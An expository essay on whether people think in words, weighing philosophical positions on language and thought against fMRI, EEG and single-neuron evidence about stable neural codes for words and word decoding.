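# Do People Think in Words? What the Brain's Word Representations and Language Areas Can Show

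## Whether people think in words: the positions and the two kinds of brain evidence

Many people say they think by talking silently to themselves. Philosophers, linguists and psychologists disagree about what this silent talk does. Some hold that it is the thinking, or part of it, so that certain thoughts consist of sentences in English, Yoruba or whatever language the thinker speaks. Others hold that people think in a different medium and use language mainly to communicate the results. The dispute concerns natural languages, which people speak or sign, rather than logic or computer code. For most of its history, people had little evidence except introspection and philosophical argument. Brain research has added two kinds. Some researchers look for a code in the brain that recurs each time a person encounters or uses a given word. Others test whether the brain's language areas become active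 when people reason, and whether people with severe language impairments from brain damage can still reason.

Introspection suggests that silent talk is common. The psychologist Russell Hurlburt gave volunteers headphones that beeped at random moments of the day, and asked them to note what was passing through their minds at each beep. Apart from people with schizophrenia, everyone reported inner speech (silently talking to oneself) at some of the beeps, from 7% to 80% of them depending on the person, and most reported it at more than half. The philosopher Carruthers, in *The cognitive functions of language* (2002), warns that the samples were small, and that volunteers may have reported sentences only because they assume thoughts come in sentences. Frequent inner speech also doesn't show that people think in words, since it could be a commentary on thinking that happens elsewhere.

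### Thinking in natural language

The most sweeping version comes from the philosopher Donald Davidson, who held that a creature cannot think unless it interprets the speech of others. On the usual reading, he argued that nobody could attribute a finely specified thought to a creature without the language to express it, and so no such thought exists. Carruthers objects that the last step appeals only to someone who already believes that thoughts depend on an interpreter. Davidson's claim also fits badly with the behavior of chimpanzees, since a low-ranking male may spend months building an alliance with the second-ranking male before the two oust the leader. More charitable readers take Davidson to have meant only that nobody could confirm that a creature without language thinks.

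Carruthers's own proposal is a narrower claim about how human minds happen to work, which evidence could refute. He supposes that the mind contains specialised systems for such things as physical objects, other minds and spatial layout, that each produces its own kind of thought without help from language, and that sentences of natural language combine these thoughts. Part of his case rests on an experiment by the psychologist Ken Cheng, who let rats find food in a rectangular box, disoriented them and put them back. The rats searched equally often in the two corners with the same geometry (a long wall on the left and a short one on the right, for example). They ignored the colours and smells that distinguished these corners, although rats use such cues in other tasks. Adult humans easily combine geometry with such cues, and Carruthers cites experiments by Linda Hermer-Vazquez and colleagues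 as strong evidence that they depend on language to do so.

On this account, an adult's unconscious thought can consist of the words and syntax of a natural language without the sound, so a person who notices no inner voice is not a counterexample.

The linguist Chomsky (2016), in *Minimal Computation and the Architecture of Language*, gives language a larger role in thought. He describes a language as a procedure in the brain that builds an unlimited number of structured expressions. Its basic operation, Merge, takes two items and forms a set that contains both. In his view, these expressions go to the systems people use to reflect, infer and plan, and turning them into speech or sign is a separate, secondary step. In "Which book will John read?", for example, the mind interprets "which book" both at the front of the sentence and as the object of "read", but speakers pronounce it only at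 the front. This saves the speaker work, but the listener has to figure out that the phrase is also the object of "read". Chomsky takes this as a sign that language suits thinking better than communication.

Chomsky's notion of language, however, differs from English as people hear it. In his account, word order arises only in speech, and the units that Merge combines are "mostly word-like but of course not words". Evidence that adults reason without English words would therefore not be enough to contradict him.

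### Thinking in a language of thought

In *The Language of Thought* (1975), the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that people think in sentences of an inner system of symbols that nobody speaks, called Mentalese or the language of thought. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, someone starts with two Mentalese sentences, one meaning that whales are mammals and one meaning that Moby Dick is a whale, and infers a third sentence, that Moby Dick is a mammal. Mentalese has words and a grammar but presumably no sounds. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, it is more like a computer's machine language than like Spanish or Haitian Creole.

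Two arguments for Mentalese start from what people can think. People can think endlessly many new thoughts with a finite stock of concepts, which makes sense if they build thoughts from reusable parts by rules. And anyone who can think that Louise called Abdel can also think that Abdel called Louise, which suggests that the parts can swap places. Both arguments support sentence-like structure in thought, but they don't favour Mentalese over English. Reasoning in creatures that have no natural language does favour Mentalese. Baboons, for example, keep track of who outranks whom in the troop. Some theorists doubt that thought needs sentences at all, and propose mental maps or images. These proposals have trouble with logic, because no map is the negation of another map. Fodor himself allowed for images alongside Mentalese.

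### Language as a tool for communication

In *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, the cognitive scientists Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024) argue that if a kind of thinking requires language, the brain's language areas should be active whenever people think in that way, and people without language should be unable to do it. They look for this activity in the language network, a set of frontal and temporal areas, mostly in the left hemisphere. These areas respond when people understand or produce speech, writing or signing, and they are sensitive to both word meaning and sentence structure. Researchers locate them in each person with a short brain scan.

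Fedorenko and colleagues conclude from scans of healthy adults and studies of people with brain damage that no form of thought tested so far needs language. They argue that language is not sufficient for thought either, because people with Williams syndrome, a genetic disorder, can have intellectual disabilities and nearly typical language. They acknowledge that researchers may still find a thinking task that engages the language areas.

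The rest of their case is about how languages are designed. Common words tend to be short. In data from 37 languages, words that depend on each other stand closer together than they would in a scrambled sentence, which plausibly makes sentences easier to produce and understand. Chomsky has long cited ambiguity as a flaw in any system meant for communication, but Fedorenko and colleagues reply that it lets speakers reuse short words and leave out what the listener already knows. This half of the case matters less here, because they concede that some of these properties may have other explanations, and because a language shaped by communication could still be useful for thinking.

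Fodor could accept nearly all of this, because he was describing what people think in, while Fedorenko and colleagues are mainly describing what language is for. They list as an open question whether thinking uses symbols at all.

Watumull (2024), a linguist in Chomsky's tradition, rejects this view in *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool*. He argues that language creates thoughts and that communicating them comes second. His main objection to the brain evidence relies on the distinction between competence, what a person knows of a language, and performance, the use of that knowledge. Some people have normal language but cannot read, yet nobody concludes that the brain evolved a separate reading faculty. In the same way, he argues, a split between language and arithmetic shows only that people can use one without the other. This objection has some force against brain scans, which do measure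 performance, but it is weaker against evidence from a patient who can neither produce nor understand sentences. Carruthers describes such a man and reasonably infers that the damage affected his knowledge of language itself.

Watumull also complains, not quite fairly, that his opponents never define "language" or "thought". Fedorenko and colleagues describe language as whatever lets people produce and interpret meaningful sequences of words, and thought as knowledge of the world together with reasoning over it. Watumull's own notion of language is much wider. It covers a general capacity for building structures out of words, musical notes or numbers, which he calls effectively a language of thought. If language is that wide, a language network that is inactive during thought is no evidence against him. He also maintains that no experiment could overturn the introspective certainty that forming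 a thought and articulating it go together. If so, brain data cannot count for or against his thesis.

Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2025), in *How important is language for human-like intelligence?*, take a middle position. They accept that the language network is inactive during nonverbal tasks, but they don't think this makes thought independent of language. Hearing a word can make an otherwise invisible object visible, and people who lack number words struggle to represent exact quantities. In their view, words give people ready-made abstractions for building their understanding of the world. They say explicitly that these effects do not make language the medium of thinking.

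### Several claims in one phrase

The claim that people think in words can mean many things, and Fedorenko and colleagues sort the possible versions along four dimensions. The first is whether the claim covers all thought or only some kinds. The second is whether thinking needs language or language just makes it faster or more accurate. The third is whether the relevant features belong to every language, as words and syntax do, or only to some, as a word for a particular concept may. The fourth is whether language matters only while a child's mind is developing or in adults too.

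Davidson claims that all thought requires language. Carruthers claims this only for thoughts that combine different domains, which he argues depend on syntax in adults as much as in children. A much weaker role for language appears in a finding about Yucatec, a Mayan language whose grammar treats many nouns the way English treats "mud". Its speakers tend to group objects by material, while English speakers tend to group them by shape. This effect comes from having learned a particular language, and it gives no reason to believe that people form Yucatec sentences in their heads while they sort objects. Similarly, few people could have acquired the concept of an electron or of DNA without language, but an adult who already has the concept might think about electrons in some other medium.

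Different claims about language and thought require different evidence. A single clear case of reasoning without language refutes the claim that all thought needs language. It doesn't refute the claim that language helps, because a person may reason without language but do worse. To test that claim, an experimenter has to disrupt language temporarily and measure whether people reason worse. Brain scans of adults cannot refute a claim about childhood.

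### What counts as a word in the brain

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Types and Tokens* uses Gertrude Stein's line "Rose is a rose is a rose is a rose" to show two ways of counting words. The line contains three types, or repeatable words ("rose", "is" and "a"), and ten tokens, or single occurrences of those words. Experimenters only ever record the brain's response to tokens, such as one volunteer reading "rose" once. Whether anything in the brain corresponds to the type is a separate question.

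A word's form, meaning its sound or spelling, is also different from the concept it expresses. The concept of a rose is the idea of the flower, which a photograph or the Spanish word "rosa" can also bring to mind. The form "rose" can appear without that concept, as in "she rose early". If a group of neurons responds to "rose", "rosa" and a picture of the flower, those neurons respond to the concept, so their activity is poor evidence that anyone thinks in English.

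The content of a thought is harder to distinguish from its vehicle. The content is what the thought is about, and the vehicle is the physical state that carries it. When a gardener thinks that the rose needs water, the content concerns a plant, and the vehicle is presumably some state of the gardener's brain. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Mental Representation* describes proposed vehicles ranging from single neurons to the activity of whole populations. Everyone in the dispute can agree about the content, but they disagree about whether the vehicle is a linguistic representation, meaning a mental representation of words or sentence structure in a natural language. Fedorenko and colleagues give the example of a person who sees nine objects and reduces the scene to a symbol. That symbol might be the word "nine", or it might be "9", which is symbolic but doesn't belong to English.

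### What the instruments record

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks oxygen in the blood, which rises where neurons have been active. The rise peaks about five seconds after the activity, so at normal reading speed the responses to neighbouring words overlap. fMRI is better at showing where activity occurs, since the smallest unit of the image is usually two or three millimetres across. Even that volume holds hundreds of thousands of neurons.

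Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages with electrodes on the scalp, and magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the magnetic fields that the brain's currents produce outside the head. Both track brain activity millisecond by millisecond, fast enough to separate one word from another. They locate that activity much less precisely, because each sensor picks up the summed activity of a great many neurons and different arrangements of sources inside the brain could produce the same readings.

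To record single neurons, surgeons have to put electrodes inside the brain. They do this for medical reasons, most often to find where a patient's epileptic seizures begin, and some patients agree to take part in experiments while the electrodes are in place. Researchers can then count the electrical pulses of individual cells. They typically record tens or hundreds of cells out of billions, in places that doctors chose for clinical reasons.

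Researchers often relate such recordings to meaning through embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, commonly several hundred, that a program computes from how a word is used in large bodies of text. The numbers for "rose" are close to those for "tulip" and far from those for "invoice". Older programs give each word type a single list, so "rose" has the same numbers whether it is the flower or the past tense of "rise". Newer language models compute a new list for each token based on its sentence. Researchers can train a program to predict brain responses from these numbers, then test it on words it was not trained on. If the predictions are good, the responses vary with something the numbers capture, which might be a word's meaning or only the kind of text it appears in.

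Researchers can use these tools to investigate two questions. The first is whether a word has a neural code that recurs each time the word occurs. If it does, the brain has physical states that could serve as words in thought. But finding these states while someone reads does not show that the person reasons with them, and Fodor would expect the symbols of Mentalese to recur too. The second question is whether people use their language areas when they reason. If those areas stay inactive, and people who have lost language can still reason, then that reasoning does not depend on the words and syntax that the language areas handle.

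## What it would take for a word to have a stable code in the brain

If researchers looked for a recurring neural code for words and failed to find one, it would be tempting to conclude that people do not think in words. Written out, this argument from instability has four premises:

1. Thinking in words means tokening word representations. A gardener who thinks "the rose needs water" in English has a brain state that is an occurrence of the word "rose".
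2. Two tokens of a word must share a type. If the gardener has this thought on Monday and again on Friday, both occurrences have to count as the same word.
3. A shared type must show up as a repeatable brain state, so the gardener's brain has to do the same thing on both days.
4. Nobody has found such a state.

Therefore people do not think in words. The weakest step in this argument is the one from a shared type to a repeatable brain state, but the others need some care too.

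### Having a word in mind

To token a word representation is to have an occurrence of it in mind. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn gave a strict account of what this involves when the word is part of a longer thought. They were arguing against connectionism, which models the mind as a network of simple nodes that excite or inhibit one another, with no stored symbols. They imagine two machines that can infer A from "A and B". The connectionist machine has a node for "A and B" that excites a node for "A". The other machine, which they call Classical, writes expressions on a tape, and whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears, it writes "P". The expression "A and B" on the tape literally contains the expression "A", whereas neither node in the network is part of the other.

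On the Classical view, then, nobody can token a complex symbol without tokening its parts. Fodor and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin later turned this into a test, counting one expression as a constituent of another only if "the first is tokened whenever the second is tokened" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). If the gardener thinks in English, and English works this way, she tokens "rose" every time she thinks that the rose needs water.

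Fodor and Pylyshyn hold that symbols correspond to real structures in the brain, and that these structures cause what the thinker does next. In their view, a symbol can extend over thousands of neurons without having parts that mean anything by themselves, so a widely spread response to "rose" doesn't contradict their view.

Their evidence is that the parts of thoughts can swap places, as the parts of sentences can. Someone who learned English from a phrase book might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, whereas a native speaker who can say one can also say the other.

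Some connectionists accept that thoughts have parts but deny that the parts must be physically present. In their models, a single activity pattern represents the whole thought, and further computation can extract the parts, just as factoring 21 gives 3 and 7 although neither numeral appears in it. Fodor and McLaughlin replied that such patterns cannot explain why people reason systematically, and the philosopher David Chalmers, among others, disagreed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Murat Aydede thinks that physically containing the parts of a thought is just one way for a brain to realize them. If he is right, a person could think an English sentence containing "rose" without a separate brain state for that word, and an experimenter would learn little from failing to find one.

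Fodor and Pylyshyn also mention a difficulty for the idea that people think in English. "The flag is red, white and blue" looks like a conjunction, but it does not follow that the flag is blue. They conclude that either English is not the language of thought, or the relation between grammar and meaning is subtler in the language of thought than in logic.

More recent defenders describe a language of thought by a cluster of properties. Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum, in *The Best Game in Town*, list six:

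- Its parts are discrete. Someone can delete "square" from "that is a pink square object" and leave the rest intact, whereas in a picture of a pink square the same patch shows both colour and shape.
- Parts are independent of their roles, so "John" is the same symbol whether John loves Mary or Mary loves John.
- Predicates combine with arguments to make something true or false, as in "John smokes".
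- It has logical operators, such as "not" and "or".
- Thinkers draw inferences from its expressions automatically, without help from natural language. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, someone who realizes that the coffee has run out moves effortlessly to the thought of stopping at the store.
- Its symbols can stand for abstract categories, such as bottles in general, without specifying a shape or colour.

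Quilty-Dunn and colleagues do not require all six properties, but they expect them to occur together. The independence of parts and roles matters most for the argument from instability. If a system had only discrete parts, GREEN could be one symbol in GREEN APPLE and a different one in GREEN PEN. Independence rules this out because it means a symbol keeps its type whatever it combines with. But none of the six properties requires a symbol to have the same neural activity each time it occurs.

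### When two tokens count as the same word

Few people would deny that the separate occurrences of a word (its tokens) are instances of one type. To infer that Moby Dick is a mammal, a thinker has to use the same symbol for whales in "whales are mammals" and in "Moby Dick is a whale". Otherwise the inference would be no better than concluding from "banks lend money" that river banks lend money.

Fodor and Pylyshyn add that a word must make roughly the same contribution to the meaning of every sentence it appears in, except in idioms such as "kicked the bucket". They suspect people overestimate how much context changes what words mean. "Chicken" names an animal in "feed the chicken" and a food in "chicken to eat", but Fodor and Pylyshyn attribute this to the word being ambiguous. If "feed the" could make a word for a food mean an animal, "feed the pork" would make sense too. This requirement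 concerns meaning and doesn't specify what neurons do.

It is much less obvious that a shared type needs a repeatable physical state. Printed and spoken words don't need one, since "rose" is the same word in any typeface or in a whisper. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Types and Tokens*, the philosopher David Kaplan goes further and holds that a token need not resemble its type at all, because the intention to produce a word is enough. His view does not carry over fully to the brain, since nobody intends a pattern of neural activity, but there is no general rule that tokens of a type must be physically alike.

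Philosophers have given three main accounts of what makes two tokens in the head the same symbol: sharing a neural property, sharing a computational role, or sharing a content. Aydede (2000) assesses all three in *On the Type/Token Relation of Mental Representations*.

Neural typing would sort mental sentences into types by their physical properties. Jones and Smith could then share the belief that snow is white only if physically identical sentence tokens occurred in their two brains. Aydede finds this extremely unlikely and sets the idea aside. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that nobody in the current literature defends neural typing, mainly because most theorists accept that physically very different systems can be in the same mental state.

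Aydede's case against physical typing concerns different people's brains, so it does not refute the narrower claim that within one person's brain, the same symbol always has the same neural properties over weeks or years. But there seems to be little reason to accept that claim in advance. A computer can store the same word as electric charge in its memory and as magnetism on a disk. Even Fodor and Pylyshyn, who take the physical reality of symbols very literally, allow "sets of functionally equivalent physical properties" in place of a single property.

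The most popular answer is that two tokens are the same symbol if they play the same computational role, meaning that the system uses them in the same way. The philosopher Susan Schneider defends a strong version, in which every aspect of the role counts. In an exchange with the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini in the Brains Blog's *On Individuating LOT Symbols*, she says programmers would find it senseless to speak of two symbols of the same type that play different causal roles in a program.

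Schneider's version divides symbols very finely. Aydede imagines that one person infers "x is neurotic" from "x is a bachelor" and another does not. If such inferences count towards a symbol's role, the two people have different symbols for bachelors. On a strict reading, a person who formed this prejudice between Monday and Friday would also have a different symbol by Friday, even if the neurons had not changed. Others count only a few privileged inferences. That works for "and", whose role is to let a thinker combine two claims and separate them again, but nobody has a principled list for "sofa". Schneider accepts the fine division and argues that psychology can accommodate it, partly because general laws about what people think can still cover people whose symbols differ. On any of these versions, the neural activity can vary as long as the rest of the system treats it the same way.

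Two tokens might be the same symbol if they have the same content, meaning that they refer to the same thing. The trouble is that thoughts about the same thing can lead to different behavior. In Aydede's example, woodchucks and groundhogs are the same animal, but people who believed that woodchucks are dangerous and groundhogs are not would flee only when they thought of the animal as a woodchuck. Content is particularly unhelpful for the claim that people think in English, since "rose" and the Spanish "rosa" would be one symbol and the thinker's language would not matter. Two quite different brain states can also be about the same flower, so shared content does not imply a shared code in the brain.

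Only neural typing makes it plausible that two tokens of the same type must share a repeatable brain state, and philosophers have abandoned neural typing. Computational role supports a weaker requirement. For the brain to use Monday's token and Friday's token in the same way, something in the brain must be able to treat them alike.

### Three grades of stability

To illustrate the difference, suppose that two neurons, A and B, respond when the gardener reads "rose", "tulip" or "invoice". A third neuron adds up their electrical pulses, and the rest of the brain treats a total of 10 as "rose", 8 as "tulip" and 2 as "invoice". The table shows the pulses from A and B, with the total in brackets, for Monday and three possible versions of Friday.

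| | "rose" | "tulip" | "invoice" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 8, 2 (10) | 6, 2 (8) | 1, 1 (2) |
| Friday, if the pattern is stable | 8, 2 (10) | 6, 2 (8) | 1, 1 (2) |
| Friday, if only the readout is stable | 3, 7 (10) | 7, 1 (8) | 0, 2 (2) |
| Friday, if only the similarities are stable | 2, 2 (4) | 4, 2 (6) | 9, 1 (10) |

Pattern stability means that the same neurons fire in a similar way each time a word occurs. It is a matter of degree, because neurons never respond in exactly the same way twice. Researchers measure it as repeat reliability.

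Readout stability means that a fixed rule for getting from the activity to the word still gives the right answer. In the example, the rule is to add A and B. Neuron A fires most for "rose" on Monday and neuron B does on Friday, but the totals are unchanged, so any process that depends on the total works as before. The similarities among the words do change. If we add up the differences neuron by neuron, "rose" is 2 away from "tulip" and 8 from "invoice" on Monday. On Friday it is 10 away from "tulip" and still 8 from "invoice", so it is now closer to "invoice".

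Similarity stability means that the words keep their distances from one another, a pattern called their representational geometry. On the last Friday in the table, "rose" is again 2 away from "tulip" and 8 away from "invoice", and "tulip" and "invoice" are 6 apart, as on Monday. But the cell that adds A and B now gets 10 for "invoice", so the rest of the brain treats it as "rose". The brain could avoid this mistake by subtracting A's pulses from 10 and then adding B's, which would again give 10 for "rose", 8 for "tulip" and 2 for "invoice". Whether brains adjust in this way as codes drift over weeks is an empirical question. An experimenter could also identify the words by matching the distances, but only with responses to the whole set of words, and only because the three distances differ.

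Pattern stability guarantees both readout stability and similarity stability, but the latter two don't guarantee each other. An experimenter who compared Monday's and Friday's patterns for "rose" would report a change in both of the last two rows, yet in the readout row the word keeps its full computational role. If computational role is what makes two tokens the same symbol, the word could have a type even if nobody has found a pattern that repeats.

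A failed readout is also weak evidence against a stable code. If a decoding program trained on Monday's data fails on Friday, the brain may have a better rule than the program's, or may have updated its own. But to show that a code is stable, a rule has to work for tokens it was not fitted to. Otherwise, a list that paired every activity pattern with the right word would make any code count as stable.

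The choice of instrument also matters, because some, such as fMRI, pool the activity of many neurons. A device that recorded only the sum of A and B would register no change for "rose" in the readout row, while an electrode on neuron A would show a drop from 8 pulses to 3. Experimenters have measured how closely responses to a word repeat, but a low figure from one instrument is only weak evidence that pooled activity or readouts vary, and a high figure is only weak evidence that individual cells are stable.

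### Stored words and words without a lexicon

Scientists also disagree about whether the brain stores words as units. Pulvermüller (1999), in *Words in the brain's language*, proposed that it does. His theory builds on the psychologist Donald Hebb's idea that when neurons are often active together, their connections strengthen until the neurons work as a unit, called a cell assembly. Pulvermüller adds that a connection weakens when one of the two neurons fires without the other. If someone often hears "rose" while looking at roses, cells that respond to the sound would become linked to cells that respond to the sight.

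In this theory, each word has its own assembly of neurons, and the assembly's location depends on the kind of word. A word's sound is represented in areas around the Sylvian fissure, the deep groove on the side of the brain, mostly in the left hemisphere. Assemblies for grammatical words such as "the" stay within those areas. Assemblies for words that name visible things also include neurons in the visual cortex, and those for action words also include neurons in the motor cortex.

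When enough cells in a word's assembly become active, the whole assembly "ignites", and activity can then circulate among its cells for a while. Ignition would give a word something close to pattern stability, since a faint or partial input would still activate the full set. But circulating activity reaches different cells at different moments, so two recordings of the same word could differ just because of their timing. Connections also keep strengthening and weakening with experience, so an assembly could presumably gain and lose cells over the years.

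Pulvermüller's evidence does not show that individual words have their own cell assemblies. He cites animal studies in which neurons fired in precisely timed sequences or in synchrony, which supports the existence of cell assemblies. In people, he cites brain scans and electrical recordings that differ between words and meaningless pseudowords, and between classes of words, such as concrete nouns and grammatical words. These differences fit the theory, but they would also appear if the brain processed the classes in different places without any fixed set of cells for "rose".

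The cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman rejected stored entries altogether in *On the Meaning of Words and Dinosaur Bones* (2009). He pointed out that readers use their knowledge of events almost immediately as they read a sentence. After "the mechanic checked the" they expect something like "brakes", and after "the journalist checked the" something like "spelling". To explain this, a mental dictionary's entry for "check" would need to contain much of what people know about mechanics and journalists, but a dictionary without such knowledge would contain very little about what words mean.

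Elman proposed instead that a word is a cue that changes the mind's current state. His model was a network that takes in one word at a time and combines it with a copy of its own previous state. The network's knowledge of a word such as "check" is in the strengths of its connections, and no part of the network holds the word itself. This knowledge appears only as the effect that "check" has on the network's state, and that effect depends on what came before.

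If Elman is right, experimenters should not expect pattern stability, because each occurrence of a word leaves the system in a somewhat different state. But in Elman's earlier simulations, the states that followed different occurrences of one word were closer to each other than to the states that followed other words, so a fixed readout could still identify the word the network had just received. If the response to "rose" changed from sentence to sentence, that would therefore favour Elman's account over Pulvermüller's, but it would not show that the brain fails to distinguish words or that people do not think in them.

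### Limits on both sides of the argument

The argument from instability is also hard to use in defense of a non-linguistic language of thought. Fodor's Mentalese needs recurring symbols as much as English does, since the inference about Moby Dick requires the Mentalese symbol for whales twice. If the lack of a repeatable brain state for each word shows that people do not think in English, a similar lack for concepts would show that they do not think in Mentalese either. Instability would give a reason to prefer Mentalese to English only if responses to the sound or spelling of words turned out to be unstable while responses to their meanings were stable.

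Defenders of Mentalese can avoid the problem by classifying its symbols by role or content, but defenders of thinking in English can do the same. Defenders of Mentalese also have trouble saying what evidence would count. Schneider (2009), in *Lot, CTM, and the elephant in the room*, complains that the language of thought programme has never given a plausible account of what a mental symbol is. In her exchange with Piccinini, she says she looked to neuroscience, including work on "grandmother" cells (neurons supposed to respond to one particular person), and found no clear way to sort brain states into types in the systems that handle general reasoning. Piccinini, in *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, is more willing to rely on neuroscience, and treats neural evidence as bearing on the inner language as well as the spoken one. He argues that what is known about neurons rules out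 Fodor's Classical version of the hypothesis and that the evidence best supports a nonclassical version.

Finding a stable code would not settle the dispute either. The light-sensitive cells at the back of the eye respond in much the same way whenever the same printed "rose" falls on the same spot, but nobody thinks people reason with those cells. Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that a symbol's structure must cause what the system does next, unlike the labels a modeller writes on the nodes of a network diagram, which can be erased without changing how the network runs. A researcher who finds that a certain activity pattern accompanies "rose" on every occasion has so far shown only that the pattern can be labelled "rose". To show that the gardener thinks with that pattern, the researcher would need evidence that it occurs while she reasons about roses and that disrupting it changes her reasoning.

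## How closely the brain's response to a word repeats

To test whether the brain's response to a word repeats, researchers present the word several times and compare the responses. Just, Cherkassky and colleagues (2010), in *A Neurosemantic Theory of Concrete Noun Representation*, did this with 60 nouns for physical objects, such as "hammer", "barn" and "celery". Eleven volunteers read each noun six times in an fMRI scanner, in a new random order each time. Each noun appeared for 3 seconds, followed by 7 seconds of rest. Because the fMRI signal lags behind neural activity, the researchers averaged the four images from a 4-second window that began 4 seconds after the noun appeared. They then calculated how far the signal in each voxel (the smallest unit of the image, here a block about 3 by 3 by 5 millimetres) had moved from its resting level. The values for all the voxels together are the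 activity pattern for that noun on that occasion.

Researchers then correlate the patterns. A correlation of 1 means that two patterns rise and fall together perfectly across the voxels, and 0 means that they are unrelated. A correlation of 0.30 between two patterns for "hammer" means little by itself, because any printed word sets off similar activity in the visual cortex. If "hammer" and "celery" also correlate at 0.30, the two "hammer" patterns are no more alike than patterns for different words. If "hammer" and "celery" correlate at 0.20, the extra 0.10 reflects something specific to the word. Researchers therefore compare same-word correlations with different-word correlations, or subtract the average response to all the words before correlating the patterns.

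Just and colleagues used correlations to choose voxels. For each of the six presentations of the 60 nouns, they listed a voxel's response to every noun, then averaged the correlations between the six lists. A voxel with a high average responds strongly to the same nouns and weakly to the same others each time. Most of their analyses use only the most stable voxels, and they excluded six more volunteers whose voxels were not stable enough, so their results describe people whose responses repeat well. Before the scan, the volunteers had also prepared properties for each noun, such as "cold", "knights" and "stone" for "castle", and they thought about these whenever the noun appeared. Some of the stability may come from repeating these rehearsed thoughts, which people don't do in ordinary reading.

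A voxel's response to a word can also be stable because of how the word looks. When volunteers read words on a screen, the most stable voxels are usually in the visual areas at the back of the brain. Just and colleagues attribute this mostly to simple visual features of the print.

The last step is decoding, in which researchers train a program on the brain's responses to some of the presentations and test whether it can identify the word from the responses to the others.

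### Noise, averaging and the noise ceiling

Two responses to the same word usually correlate weakly. The correlation might be 0.10, for example, after removing whatever all words have in common. The simplest model of such data splits each response into a part specific to the word, which is the same every time, and a remainder that varies unpredictably between presentations. If the word's part has variance S (a measure of how widely its values spread) and the remainder has variance N, the expected correlation between two presentations is r = S / (S + N). When r is 0.10, the remainder has nine times the variance of the word's part.

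When researchers average k presentations, the word's part stays the same while the remainders partly cancel, and their variance falls to N / k. Putting N / k in place of N gives the Spearman-Brown formula:

r_k = k r / (1 + (k − 1) r)

Here r_k is the expected correlation between two separate averages of k presentations each. If r is 0.10, averages of 10 presentations have a reliability of 1 / 1.9, or 0.53, and averages of 30 have a reliability of 3 / 3.9, or 0.77. Reaching 0.90 takes 81 presentations.

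A low correlation between single presentations can arise because the equipment adds noise to a response that is the same each time, or because the brain responds differently each time. Suppose two gardeners both have a correlation of 0.10 for "rose". The first gardener's brain responds identically at every presentation, and all the variation comes from the equipment. The second gardener's equipment adds a third as much noise, and most of the variation comes from the brain. The formula predicts the same rise for both, to 0.53 and then 0.77, provided that the brain's changes are unrelated from one presentation to the next. Averaging removes the second gardener's real variation along with the noise, so even a high correlation between averages does not show that any single response looks much like the average.

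To tell whether the variation comes from the equipment or the brain, researchers have to change something that does not affect the equipment. For example, if responses to "rose" are more alike when the word occurs in similar sentences, some of the variation probably comes from the brain.

Noise also limits how well any model can predict the responses. Researchers account for this with the noise ceiling, the correlation expected from a model that predicted the word's part of the response perfectly. The ceiling is the square root of the reliability, and in this example it comes to 0.32 for single presentations and 0.73 for averages of ten. A model that correlates with single presentations at 0.25 has therefore reached about four-fifths of the ceiling. Noise alone would not explain a correlation of only 0.05.

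The ceiling doesn't separate noise from an unstable code either, because anything that doesn't repeat counts as noise. If the response to "rose" changed with the sentence, a ceiling estimated from repeats in different sentences would be too low, and a model that took the sentence into account could exceed it.

### Decoding words, from seven to 250

Suppes, Lu and Han (1997), in *Brain wave recognition of words*, tried to recognise seven words ("first", "second", "third", "yes", "no", "right" and "left") from the EEG recordings of seven men. They presented each word 100 times to each man. All seven listened to the words, and five also read them and said them silently. For each word, they averaged the recordings from 50 presentations into a template and the other 50 into five test waves of ten each. They then matched each test wave to the template that differed from it least. This identified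 the correct word for 34% to 97% of test waves, depending on the man and the condition, compared with 14% expected from guessing. For one man whose averaged recordings scored 91%, they also tried single presentations, which scored between 39% and 46%.

These scores are too high because Suppes and colleagues tried many frequency filters and up to 60 sensors, then reported the combination that did best on the test waves. A fair test would use one set of recordings to choose the filter and sensor and another to score them. Their significance tests accounted for the choice of sensor but not the choice of filter. This selection can't explain the best result, in which 34 of 35 test waves matched the right template when five would match by chance, but the weaker results are less certain.

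*Brain-wave recognition of sentences* (Suppes, Han and Lu, 1998), their follow-up, has the same problem. One man heard 12 short sentences, such as "Bill sees Susan", 50 times each. The researchers correctly identified the sentence from 93% of test waves averaged over five presentations and from 47% of single presentations, against 8% by chance. Another man heard seven words 80 times each, and they correctly identified the word from 69% of waves averaged over eight presentations, against 14% by chance.

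They also replaced the part of a sentence's template that covered the first word with the same word's wave from another sentence. Recognition was still 82%, compared with 53% when they put in a different name. It fell to 18% when they pieced together the whole template from other sentences. The wave for "Bill" in one sentence could apparently partly substitute for the wave for "Bill" in another, but word waves were not interchangeable enough to rebuild a whole sentence reliably.

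In 2008, Tom Mitchell and colleagues tested whether a program could predict the brain's response to nouns missing from its training data. They used fMRI to record responses to 60 nouns, each shown six times with a picture. They described each noun by how often it occurs near each of 25 verbs, such as "taste" and "push", in a large body of text. From the training nouns, the program learned how these frequencies relate to activity at each voxel, and used this to predict patterns for new nouns. Given two new nouns and the two real patterns they evoked, it matched them correctly 77% of the time, against 50% by chance. A program that had only memorised a pattern for each noun could not have done this. But because the volunteers also saw pictures, the program may have relied partly on how the objects look.

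Just and colleagues therefore used words alone. They found three main dimensions, which they labelled manipulation, shelter and eating, in the responses to their 60 nouns. They could identify nouns from this set with good accuracy using activity from only 16 brain locations linked to these dimensions.

Researchers can also decode words from EEG and MEG recordings made while people read or listen to ordinary text. In *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings*, d'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues (2025) combined nine sets of these recordings from 723 people, who read or heard Dutch, English or French. For each word, their program takes three seconds of recording and predicts the word's embedding. It then ranks the 250 most frequent words by how close their embeddings are to the prediction. A word counts as decoded if it ranks in the top ten, so chance is 10 in 250, or 4%.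 Because a few words such as "the" make up a large part of any text, the researchers scored each word separately and averaged the scores.

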